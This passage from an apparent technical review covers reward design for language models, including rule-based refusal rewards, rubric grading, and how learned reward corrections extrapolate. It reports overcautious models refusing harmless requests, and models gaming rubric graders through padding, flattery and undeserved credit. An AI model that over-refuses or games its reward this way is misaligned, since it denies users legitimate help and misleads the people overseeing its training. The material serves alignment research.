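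Five more features sort answers into classes that range from ideal to disallowed. To get the probability that an answer is an ideal hard refusal, for example, the program multiplies the probabilities that it apologises, declines, adds nothing else and so on, then rescales the five classes to sum to 1. This makes 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The total reward for an answer y to a request x is

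$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where the φ are the features and the w are their weights.

The researchers labelled only 518 answers, marking which propositions were true of each, whereas Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations. They rewrote the grader's instructions by hand until its verdicts matched these labels well, but they did not fit the weights to the labels.

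### Fitting the weights

The weights come from synthetic comparisons. For each of about 6,700 requests, a language model wrote four answers of different quality. If the policy called for a hard refusal, the four answers were a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and an answer with the disallowed content. Automatic checks confirmed that each answer had the intended traits. The policy determines how such answers rank, so people didn't have to rank them.

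For each pair in which answer a ranks above answer b, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\bigr)$$

This is the hinge loss mentioned earlier, with a margin of 1. Mu and colleagues also penalized large weights (shrinkage), choosing the strongest penalty that did not increase ranking errors on held-out answers. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per category are enough for a low error rate because there are few weights to learn.

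Suppose someone asks for malware disguised as a website, and we use only three propositions. The scores and probabilities below are invented. The last two columns give the total reward under two sets of weights, each listed in the order refuses, judgmental, disallowed.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Total with 1, −1.5, −2 | Total with 1, −1.5, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
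| Short refusal | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Working malware | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −1.25 |

The helpfulness score alone ranks the three answers in exactly the wrong order. The first set of weights moves the short refusal to the top, but the malware is still 0.1 points ahead of the scolding refusal, which adds 1.1 to the loss. The short refusal leads the malware by slightly under 1 point, which adds another 0.05. Doubling the weight on disallowed content puts every pair in the right order with a lead of at least 1 point, so the loss falls to zero.

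Once the hinge loss is zero, training stops increasing the penalty on malware. If reinforcement learning later produces malware that the helpfulness model scores at 6, its total is 2.25, which is higher than the short refusal's. Malware can also outscore the refusal if the grader fails to recognise it. The original malware's total rises to 1.95 if the grader puts the probability of disallowed content at 10% instead of 90%. The weights therefore guarantee the right order only for answers like the synthetic ones.

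### Safer answers and fewer needless refusals

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from data on helpfulness. The second also learned from safety labels by experienced human annotators, who rated four answers to each safety-related request. The third used the rules. Researchers from the team judged the answers without knowing which model produced them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

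| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human safety labels was the safest, but it refused 15% of harmless requests. In one example, it refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball. Training with the rules avoided nearly all of these refusals and prevented more than half of the helpfulness-only model's unsafe answers.

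The F1 scores understate how much the rules improve safety over helpfulness training alone. The rule-trained model leads by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, but 283 of the 353 test requests were harmless, and the safety score apparently counts the answers to those too. The gap is much wider on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The researchers' own grader found disallowed content in 31% of the helpfulness-only model's answers and 4% of the rule-trained model's. With Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, the figures were 14% and 5%. The model trained on human labels stayed at about 1% or less by either measure, so a developer who cared only about preventing unsafe answers would prefer it. The three models scored about the same on four tests of general ability.

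### Which part of the method does the work

Mu and colleagues also trained a model on only 518 human-labelled answers, to match the number of labels used for the rules. The table compares it with variants of the rule-based method, all on much smaller models than before. The last column shows the share of hard refusals in the ideal style, which is short, polite and free of lectures. In some variants, the models learned to imitate the ideal synthetic answers before reinforcement learning.

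| Training | F1 | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 89.9 | 0.0% |
| 518 human-labelled answers | 81.5 | 1.2% |
| All human safety labels | 85.7 | 93.8% |
| Imitation, no rule reward | 92.3 | 0.0% |
| Rule reward, no imitation | 92.2 | 61.7% |
| Both, without the helpfulness score on safety requests | 92.7 | 74.4% |
| Both, with hand-set weights | 92.9 | 67.5% |
| Both, with fitted weights (the full method) | 94.1 | 76.7% |

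With equal numbers of human labels, the rules perform far better than the human-data model. Mu and colleagues caution that the comparison is only rough, because different people labelled the two datasets. The rules also needed their 518 labels only to teach the grader what the propositions mean, since the researchers had written down what a good answer looks like and used a program to produce thousands of ranked examples. The human-data model had to infer the whole policy from its 518 answers. The comparison therefore shows how much a written policy and a capable grader help, but not that learning any correction to a helpfulness score takes fewer labels than learning a new reward.

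The F1 scores of the partial versions are within two standard errors of the full method's, so they are weak evidence of which part matters. The versions differ more clearly in refusal style. Models that only imitated ideal answers lost the ideal refusal style during reinforcement learning on helpfulness, and the rule reward preserved it. Having the rules helped more than fitting their weights. The researchers also set values by hand, spacing the five classes evenly from 10 for an ideal answer to −10 for a disallowed one. These values worked nearly as well as the fitted weights but caused more needless refusals. When the values ran from 1 to −1 instead, only 2.9% of refusals were in the ideal style, presumably because the helpfulness score outweighed such small differences.

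Removing the proxy, a helpfulness score, from safety requests also changed little. The rules capture almost everything that matters about a refusal, so the proxy adds little there. It is more useful for ordinary requests, which no rule covers, and for harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where the rules can penalise a refusal but can't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

### Correcting an overcautious reward model

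The same rules can also correct a proxy that is too cautious. When Mu and colleagues added them to the reward model trained on human safety labels, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, needless refusals fell by 10 points and the answers became safer. Unlike PBRR, which mainly lowers rewards, this correction has to raise some rewards and lower others, depending on the request. The sign of each weight determines the direction of the change.

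Their first human-data model was so overcautious that it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Safety labels made up only 1% of all the comparisons. Of the labelled examples for harmless requests, only a third included a refusal that annotators had rated badly, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to add bad refusals to the data by hand and retrain the reward model.

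Mu and colleagues conclude that rules work better as a separate term than as instructions for labelling data. Comparison data must cover every rule in the right proportions, and developers may not notice a gap until reinforcement learning has finished. With a separate term, the grader penalises a needless refusal as soon as it occurs. If the safety policy changes, developers can rewrite a proposition and refit the weights without collecting new human comparisons.

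### Dependence on the grader

The method works well only with a capable grader. Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes, from a tiny model to one about as large as GPT-4. The table shows each grader's average accuracy on the propositions and how often the fitted total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one.

| Grader | Accuracy on propositions | Errors on hard refusals | Errors on harmless requests |
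|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 75% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 94% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The total reward can rank refusals correctly even when the grader is poor. With the medium grader, which recognised a statement of inability to comply only 29% of the time, it still ranked nearly all hard refusals correctly. Fitting the weights can presumably compensate for the grader's errors by relying on other propositions, or by reversing the sign of the weight on one that the grader consistently gets wrong. But reweighting doesn't help if the grader can't distinguish good answers to harmless requests from bad ones, so models trained with small graders were about as safe as the others but refused more often.

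Applying the rules also requires knowing which type of response a request calls for. During training, an automatic classifier made this decision, and human labels disagreed with it on 15% of the requests it marked as harmless. If those disagreements are the classifier's errors, the rules rewarded the model for answering requests it should have refused. Mu and colleagues also expect rules to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, because it is hard to write propositions that define, for example, a good essay. A rule could still forbid slang and leave the rest to the learned reward.

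### Rules learned from preferences

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, let a language model find the rules. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 256 pairs of answers with preference labels and asked it to explain each preference. It then extracted general rules from its own reasoning and merged the duplicates, which typically shortened the list to 1–2% of its original length. During training, a small model checks which of the rules an answer satisfies. The reward, apart from the usual KL penalty, is

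$$r = r_{\text{learned}} + 10\,\times\,(\text{share of rules satisfied}) - 7.5$$

Satisfying another tenth of the rules is therefore worth 1 point of learned reward. The −7.5 has no effect on training, because GRPO subtracts each group's average reward. Wang and Xiong weighted every rule equally and adjusted the overall scale to match the learned reward. Unlike Mu and colleagues, they didn't fit the weights to the learned reward's errors.

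Llama-3-8B trained with the rules added to a learned reward won 21.6% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4's and adjusts for length. The model trained on the same learned reward alone won 15.1%, and the best of several versions tuned to control length won 16.8%. When training ran twice as long, the win rate on a different test fell after about 50 steps without the rules but held steady with them. But these checks used only 128 examples each, and tuning for length also prevented the decline.

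Much of the improvement may have come from a small change in the instructions: the model that checked the rules could mark a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise. In versions without the conciseness requirement or without the scaling, the win rate was between 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the best version without rules. The extracted rules alone therefore don't explain the improvement. Requiring conciseness for every rule works much like a length penalty, which the learned reward model probably needed.

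Rules can also supply the labels for training a reward model instead of adding to its score. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) start with 100 safety rules and choose five for each pair of answers. They favour the rules on which the two answers differ most, but also consider relevance to the prompt. A language model scores both answers on those five rules, and the answer with the higher average is labelled as preferred.

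Training an existing reward model on 1,000 such labels raised its score on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 92.7 to 95.1. Averaging all 100 rules gave 93.9, perhaps because many rules don't distinguish the two answers and only dilute the ones that do. But when a harmless request contained alarming words, the new model preferred the helpful answer less often, 93.2% of the time instead of 96.4%. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled a set of human preferences. Putting rules into the reward model's training data again made it more cautious, the side effect that Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

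### Multiplying helpfulness by safety in GPT-5

OpenAI later multiplied the reward terms instead of adding them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that training a model to either comply or refuse makes its response depend too much on how a request sounds. In their example, a user asks for the exact battery, wire length and current needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details when the question was worded like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

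Their method judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model gives it a helpfulness score h and another a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

A response that seriously violates the safety policy has s = 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal. If a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and a refusal with good alternatives has h = 0.5, the second receives five times the reward. By contrast, Mu and colleagues' rules for hard refusals penalise such additions.

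The product doesn't remove every incentive to break the policy. Safety scores between 0 and 1 represent borderline or minor violations. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 earns 0.54, slightly more than the safe refusal with alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Three to five reviewers compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 real prompts on topics related to illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and judged for themselves what was safe. Yuan and colleagues ran the same comparison between o3, which had learned to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new method.

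| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, with the new method | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. The main exception was in a larger automatic evaluation, where the new method was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, because the new model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

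The controlled experiment is good evidence that the method works as a whole, but it gives only weak evidence that multiplying the scores helps, because the researchers made other changes too. They changed the example answers that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, and they replaced a reward for refusing correctly with one for being helpful within the policy. A weighted sum of the same two scores might have worked as well. Damani and colleagues' countdown experiment is a more direct test because it changed only how the scores were combined.

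These papers show that OpenAI used a weighted rule reward in GPT-4 and a product in GPT-5. In between, it trained o1 and o3 with *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason about the written policy before it answers. The policy that Mu and colleagues published is only an example, so it doesn't show which rules any deployed model had to follow. OpenAI may also train its current models differently.

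### How models exploit rules

Outside safety training, developers increasingly use *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria written for a specific prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a rubric's score as the entire reward and leaves learning the weights to future work. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric score with automatic code checks and a language model's overall rating of the answer. It puts the rating on the same scale as the other two so that the rating doesn't dominate.

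The fixed points a rubric assigns to a criterion may not reflect how well that criterion indicates an answer's quality. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the criteria like exam questions. Its model uses the text of the prompt and the criterion to predict how hard the criterion is to satisfy and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. The model then estimates an answer's quality from which criteria the answer passes and fails.

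Better weights don't help if the grader credits criteria that the answer fails to meet. To measure how often this happens, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics as the only reward. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger language models whether the model deserved credit for the criteria it had just begun to earn credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

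| Grader used in training | Wrong credits in medicine | Wrong credits in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, a growing share of what the model learned was how to get undeserved credit. A third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In other cases, the grader assumed a claim that the answer never made, or accepted an answer because it was on roughly the right topic. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that a better grader reduces such exploits without eliminating any type. Mu and colleagues' propositions should be less vulnerable to the most common mistake, because each covers a single thing.

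A model can also exploit what a rubric leaves out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred its answers on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on checking facts or avoiding faults. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

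Adding a learned reward might discourage some of this padding, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. Learned reward models also often favour long answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and self-praise as further exploits, and provides a testbed in which researchers give the grader a known bias and observe how the model learns to exploit it.

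*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares this kind of reward hacking to overfitting, in which the model fits one imperfect rubric too closely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a possible remedy that resembles a standard defence against overfitting. The training program ignores a random part of the rubric at each step, so a fixed template is less likely to earn a high reward. It can also drop similar criteria together, because any near-duplicate left in would still reward the same trick.

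Rules for refusals are harder to exploit in this way. Of the 15 propositions that Mu and colleagues use for hard refusals, 12 describe things the answer should not contain, such as threats, lectures or extra material. A model can't collect more reward by padding its answer, because the ideal is a short apology and a statement that it can't help. Rules for complying with harmless requests don't provide this protection, because a good answer can take many forms and the learned helpfulness score is needed to rank them.

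## How a correction behaves in states no one labelled

Labels specify a learned correction only for the behaviour they cover, whereas a rule against threats applies to every answer a grader can read. In unlabelled states, the corrected reward is the proxy plus whatever the correction returns, which depends on the kind of function the engineer chose. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the general point that, for any finite range of training data, infinitely many processes agree to any chosen precision inside the range and disagree arbitrarily outside it.

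### Four ways to continue a correction

Suppose a car drives for a fixed time at a speed x between 0 and 10, and its reward at each step depends only on x. The proxy reward is x. The true reward is x up to a speed of 5 and 10 − x above it, so the best speed is 5. There are enough labels to determine the correction at speeds up to 7, but none above 7. The correction is 0 up to 5 and 10 − 2x from 5 to 7, so it is −4 at 7.

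A second, hypothetical car has the same true reward at speeds up to 7, but above 7 its true reward equals the proxy, because it can only go that fast in a fenced lane where nobody walks. Every label is the same for both cars. The table shows the results of four ways of extending the correction beyond 7.

| Correction beyond 7 | Corrected reward at 10 | Speed chosen | True reward, first car | True reward, fenced lane |
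|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to zero | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stays at −4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Continues in a straight line | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps the ratio of 3/7 to the proxy | 4.3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For the first car, only the straight line and the constant ratio keep the best speed at 5. For the second, using either one loses half of the available reward, and a correction that returns to zero is exactly right. The engineer can't tell from the labels which car this is.

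The constant ratio also works for the first car only because the car can't go faster than 10. At speeds above about 11.7, three sevenths of the proxy exceeds 5. The corrected reward also rises from 3 at a speed of 7 to 4.3 at 10, so a policy that has reached 7 and improves in small steps could speed up instead of slowing down.

### What different models do

A table stores a separate correction for each state and action. With shrinkage, any entry that no label involves stays at zero, so the reward returns abruptly to the proxy. With a *Gaussian process*, the reward returns gradually, because the process predicts each correction mainly from nearby data. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) illustrates this with a process fitted to 15 noisy points on a sloping wave. Far from the points, the prediction reverts to the average assumed in advance, which was zero. If the engineer instead assumes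 an average of −6, the first car's reward at speed 10 tends towards 4, and the car stays at speed 5.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) fits a Gaussian process to pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't require numerical ratings. It models the whole reward. Modelling only the correction would make the reward default to the proxy in unlabelled states.

Many reward models are neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged, so the resulting function is made of straight pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on various curves and found that their predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training data, where a fitted line always explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. They also proved,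 for very wide two-layer networks, that the slope in any direction away from the origin approaches a constant. A ReLU correction would therefore probably suit the first car, because the bend at 5 lies inside the labelled range. It would miss the second car's change at 7.

With several inputs, a network may extrapolate along a line with the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network can learn a linear function everywhere if its data cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the data were much larger. If every labelled drive took place on dry ground, the labels don't determine how the correction should change with wetness, but the learned correction may still change with it. The choice of zero for an input can also matter. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent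 Kernel*, Kim (2025) derives a case in which a network extrapolates along a curve close to the origin.

A correction that continues in a straight line also has no limit, so a small error in its slope can become a large bonus in an unusual state. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network, keeps the average prediction of a very wide trained network bounded. In the paper's tests on small networks, predictions outside the data soon levelled off with layer normalisation, but continued the trend at the edge of the data without it.

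Cao and colleagues' correction ends in a tanh, which directly bounds it. The bound limits the damage from a bad extrapolation, but it also limits how much the correction can offset a growing proxy. If the correction for the first car can't go below −B, the reward at speed 10 is at least 10 − B, so a speed of 5 can have a higher reward only if B is greater than 5.

Networks that take images or text as input often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. They trace the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker activations, so the network's fixed terms dominate the output.

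When a correction is fitted to ratings with squared error, the best constant is the average correction in the labelled data. If the labels for the first car are spread evenly from 0 to 7, the average is about −0.6, which leaves a reward of 9.4 at speed 10. Comparisons of equal-length segments don't favour one constant over another, so the finding doesn't predict where a correction fitted only to preferences would settle. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. Such inputs matter for rewards because training a policy is a search for states that score highly, which is closer to attacking the network than to blurring or rotating a photograph.

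Cao and colleagues also give their correction the proxy's value as an input. The correction can then apply to new states that have familiar proxy values. This is useful if the proxy makes the same mistake everywhere, as their reversed proxy did. But suppose a delivery robot's proxy is the number of parcels it delivers per hour, and every labelled run with a high value involved speeding. A correction that relies on this value would also penalise a robot that delivers as many parcels by finding a shorter route.

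### When to fall back on the proxy

The argument for letting the correction return to zero is that the proxy's designer knew something about nearly every state. The formula for the factory yard deducts 10 points for hitting a forklift even if every labelled drive took place among crates. In the tomato task, the proxy already rewarded tomatoes that the reference policy never watered, so the robot trained with PBRR could find them. The engineer can also work out what a formula rewards in a new state, while predicting how a network will extrapolate is much harder.

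However, the proxy's errors are often worst in states nobody checked, and training pushes the policy towards high-scoring behaviour that the designer did not anticipate. A correction that fades outside the labelled states can make this worse, because lowering the reward for labelled behaviour makes unlabelled behaviour relatively more attractive. The first car's corrected reward falls from 5 to 3 as its speed rises to 7, then climbs to 10 at speeds nobody has labelled.

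I would therefore fall back on the proxy only where its designer plausibly considered the situation.

 

### Treating the proxy as evidence about familiar situations

Inverse reward design makes this idea precise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tests a proxy, at least mentally, in some design environment, and is more likely to choose it the better the resulting behaviour is there. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in that environment, and w the unknown true weights. By Bayes' rule,

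$$P(w \mid \text{proxy}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where P(w) is the belief about the weights before seeing the proxy, and β expresses how reliably the designer picks good proxies. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would require planning with each of them, so the researchers approximate it.

In their example, a robot's designer pictured dirt, grass and a target, but not lava. The design environment contains no lava, so no proxy can lead the robot to touch it there. The weight on lava therefore multiplies zero in both the numerator and Z(w), and the proxy doesn't change the robot's initial uncertainty about that weight.

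To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples many possible weights and scores each step of a path using the sample that gives it the lowest reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this method on grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the proxy literally. It could do so even with no feature for lava, using only 50 numbers that described each square's appearance. The method did less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer a linear reward on the 50 numbers from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels, which was harder because the labels are a non-linear function of those numbers.

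If the designer of the speed proxy considered only speeds up to 5, worst-case planning keeps the car at 5. That is right for the first car but makes the second car score 5 points less than it could. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their robot, which would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They propose asking the designer further questions, and preference labels could serve that purpose.

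Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which sampled weights look worst. Of the reference points compared, the average features from the design environment worked best. The method assumes that the reward is linear in its features, and it has to solve planning problems during inference. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the linearity assumption, requiring only that it be feasible to infer a distribution over possible true rewards.

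### Causal confusion

A learned reward can also rank labelled behaviour correctly for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models from scratch on 52,326 error-free comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, in which a robot had to reach a point, feed a person or scratch an itch.

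| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked, since each learned reward scored the bad policy above the policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the labelled trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The true reward bends at the mouth, as the first car's does at a speed of 5, but the labels barely covered states past the mouth.

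The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the labelled data, faster rotation was associated with slightly higher reward, so the model learned a small positive slope for rotation speed. Training then increased the speed far beyond anything in the data, until the small slope produced a large reward.

Increasing the number of labelled comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%. A larger network matched the true reward more closely on the labelled behaviour but less closely on the behaviour that training produced. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the misused input was relevant. For scratching, the most effective change was adding an input that recorded whether the robot had made a proper scratching motion.

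Tien and colleagues didn't test corrections. A good proxy should prevent some of these failures. For example, Cao and colleagues' arm proxies use the actual distance to the object, so the correction doesn't have to learn that overshooting is bad. But a correction can still attribute a penalty to the wrong feature. Suppose every fast drive in the factory yard took the northern route and every slow drive took the southern one. The labels imply a total penalty of 0.7 points per second for fast northern driving, but they don't show whether the speed or the route is responsible. A squared penalty on the two weights splits the 0.7 points evenly, assigning 0.35 to speed and 0.35 to the route.

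This correction fits every label, and the labels consistently favoured slow driving. But when a delivery blocks the southern route, the correction makes the car speed. A fast northern drive earns 9.5 − 3.5 = 6 points, while a slow one spends 20 seconds on the penalised route and earns 8 − 7 = 1. A few labels on slow northern drives would have shown whether the labellers objected to speed or to the northern route.

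### Uncertainty, pessimism and new labels

A common way to detect such gaps is to fit several corrections from different random starting weights and see where they disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but models of the same type can extrapolate in the same way, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Several ReLU corrections that fit the first car's labels would probably all continue downwards to about −10, and they would agree just as closely in the fenced lane, where the right value is zero.

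*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem using a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. At 56.3% of the distant test points, the training data determined the answer for a model that had recovered the exact rule. Ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on those points, while measures based on distance from the data rated them as the most uncertain, even though their answers were determined. An engineer who uses either measure is still assuming something about the form of the correction.

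Once there is an estimate of uncertainty, the engineer can subtract it from the reward:

$$r = p + \bar g - k\,s$$

Here ḡ is the average correction, s is its standard deviation, and k sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose a Gaussian process for the first car has a standard deviation of 5 far from the labels, where its average is zero. The reward at speed 10 is then 10 − 5k, so k must exceed 1 for the car to prefer a speed of 5. The same k makes the second car miss the fenced lane. If the members of an ensemble agree on a wrong correction, s is close to zero and pessimism has almost no effect.

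Kang and colleagues suggest making the default prediction cautious. They trained image classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network that ignored the image would do best to abstain, so the classifiers abstain more often when their predictions drift towards the constant default on unfamiliar images. A reward designer could similarly make a correction default to a penalty.

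Penalising unfamiliar behaviour can fail if the penalty depends on another learned model to detect that behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish labelled behaviour from the policy's behaviour, then subtracted from the reward a penalty based on the network's output. Performance got worse at the penalty strengths they tried, apparently because the policy could exploit the penalty as well as the reward. The network stayed fixed while the policy trained, so, like the learned reward, it was applied to behaviour unlike its training data.

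New labels from the current policy address the gap directly, but they correct overrated behaviour more readily than underrated behaviour. Suppose the first car can drive only at whole-number speeds and its correction is a table. It first chooses 10, and a label shows that the true reward there is 0. It then tries 9 and 8, and after three rounds it settles at 5. The policy chose the overrated speeds, so they were labelled and corrected. In the fenced lane, a correction that continues in a straight line keeps the car at 5, so labels from its own drives never show that 10 is better.

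This makes falling back on an overly generous proxy more reasonable in a simulator, where a bad trial uses only computing time and a label. On a real vehicle, the trial at speed 10 might injure someone, which is usually worse than missing a better speed. Engineers can still look for underrated behaviour by choosing the test drives themselves, such as supervised runs in the fenced lane, instead of leaving the choice to the policy.

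Repeated labelling doesn't always work. Tien and colleagues added comparisons involving ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, but the policy still performed badly even though the reward ranked held-out pairs well. Their results may differ from PBRR's partly because they kept adjusting the same network, whereas PBRR starts from a proxy and fits a new correction to all the labels in every round. PBRR's labels still cover only the behaviour its policies have reached so far. In the glucose task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

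## What physical models with learned corrections show about extrapolation

Scientists who add learned corrections to physical models can test them on new conditions by heating a sample further or throwing an object to a new target and measuring what happens. Reward models are harder to check because nobody can look up the true reward of an unlabelled state. The physical experiments show how much data a good starting model saves and why a correction that fits its data well can still fail outside the range of that data.

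### Correcting cheap calculations in chemistry

Chemists often need to know the energy it takes to pull a molecule apart into its atoms. Accurate methods of calculating it are slow. Fast methods are typically wrong by several kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), while chemists aim for an error of about 1. Ramakrishnan, Rupp and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations*, kept a fast method and trained a model to predict its error, an approach they call Δ-machine learning. For a molecule R, the prediction is

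$$\text{fast result}(R) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, e^{-|R_i - R|/\sigma}$$

where the R_i are the N training molecules, the α_i are fitted weights and σ is a width. The exponential is close to zero for a molecule unlike any in the training set, so the prediction there returns to the fast method.

They tested this on 6,095 molecules, each made of seven carbon, ten hydrogen and two oxygen atoms. The table shows the average error in kcal/mol on molecules outside the training set, for three starting methods. PM7 is the fastest. PBE and B3LYP are slower methods from a family called density functional theory.

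| Training molecules | PM7 | PBE | B3LYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A model that learned the whole energy, with no starting method, did worse than every model that learned a correction. The quality of the starting method also mattered a great deal. Correcting B3LYP with 100 training molecules gave a lower error than correcting PM7 with 5,000. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the errors as falling at similar rates for different starting methods. On their logarithmic scales, this means a better starting method divides the amount of data needed by a roughly constant factor, so it saves more examples when higher accuracy is required.

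A starting method with a larger error can be the better one to correct. In a preliminary test, the researchers predicted the energy of a molecule's outermost electrons. One starting method was off by 0.78 electronvolts on average and another by more than 2. Training a correction on 1,000 molecules reduced the first error to 0.23 and the second to less than 0.1. The researchers infer that the second method's errors vary more smoothly from one molecule to the next.

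They also tried refitting PM7's internal parameters to the accurate data before learning a correction. This helped when there were few training molecules, but the advantage disappeared beyond 1,000. The refitted formula still had a fixed form, which couldn't reproduce the finer differences between molecules with any choice of parameters.

One of their tests went slightly beyond the training set. They created 9,868 new molecules by changing the spatial arrangement of the original ones and calculated accurate energies for 3,000 of them. The B3LYP correction, trained on 1,000 of the original molecules, had an average error of 0.8 on the new ones, up from 0.7. The PM7 correction had five times as much training data, but its error doubled from 1.7 to 3.5. PM7 is the weaker starting method, so its correction had more to learn, and that correction transferred less well to the new molecules.

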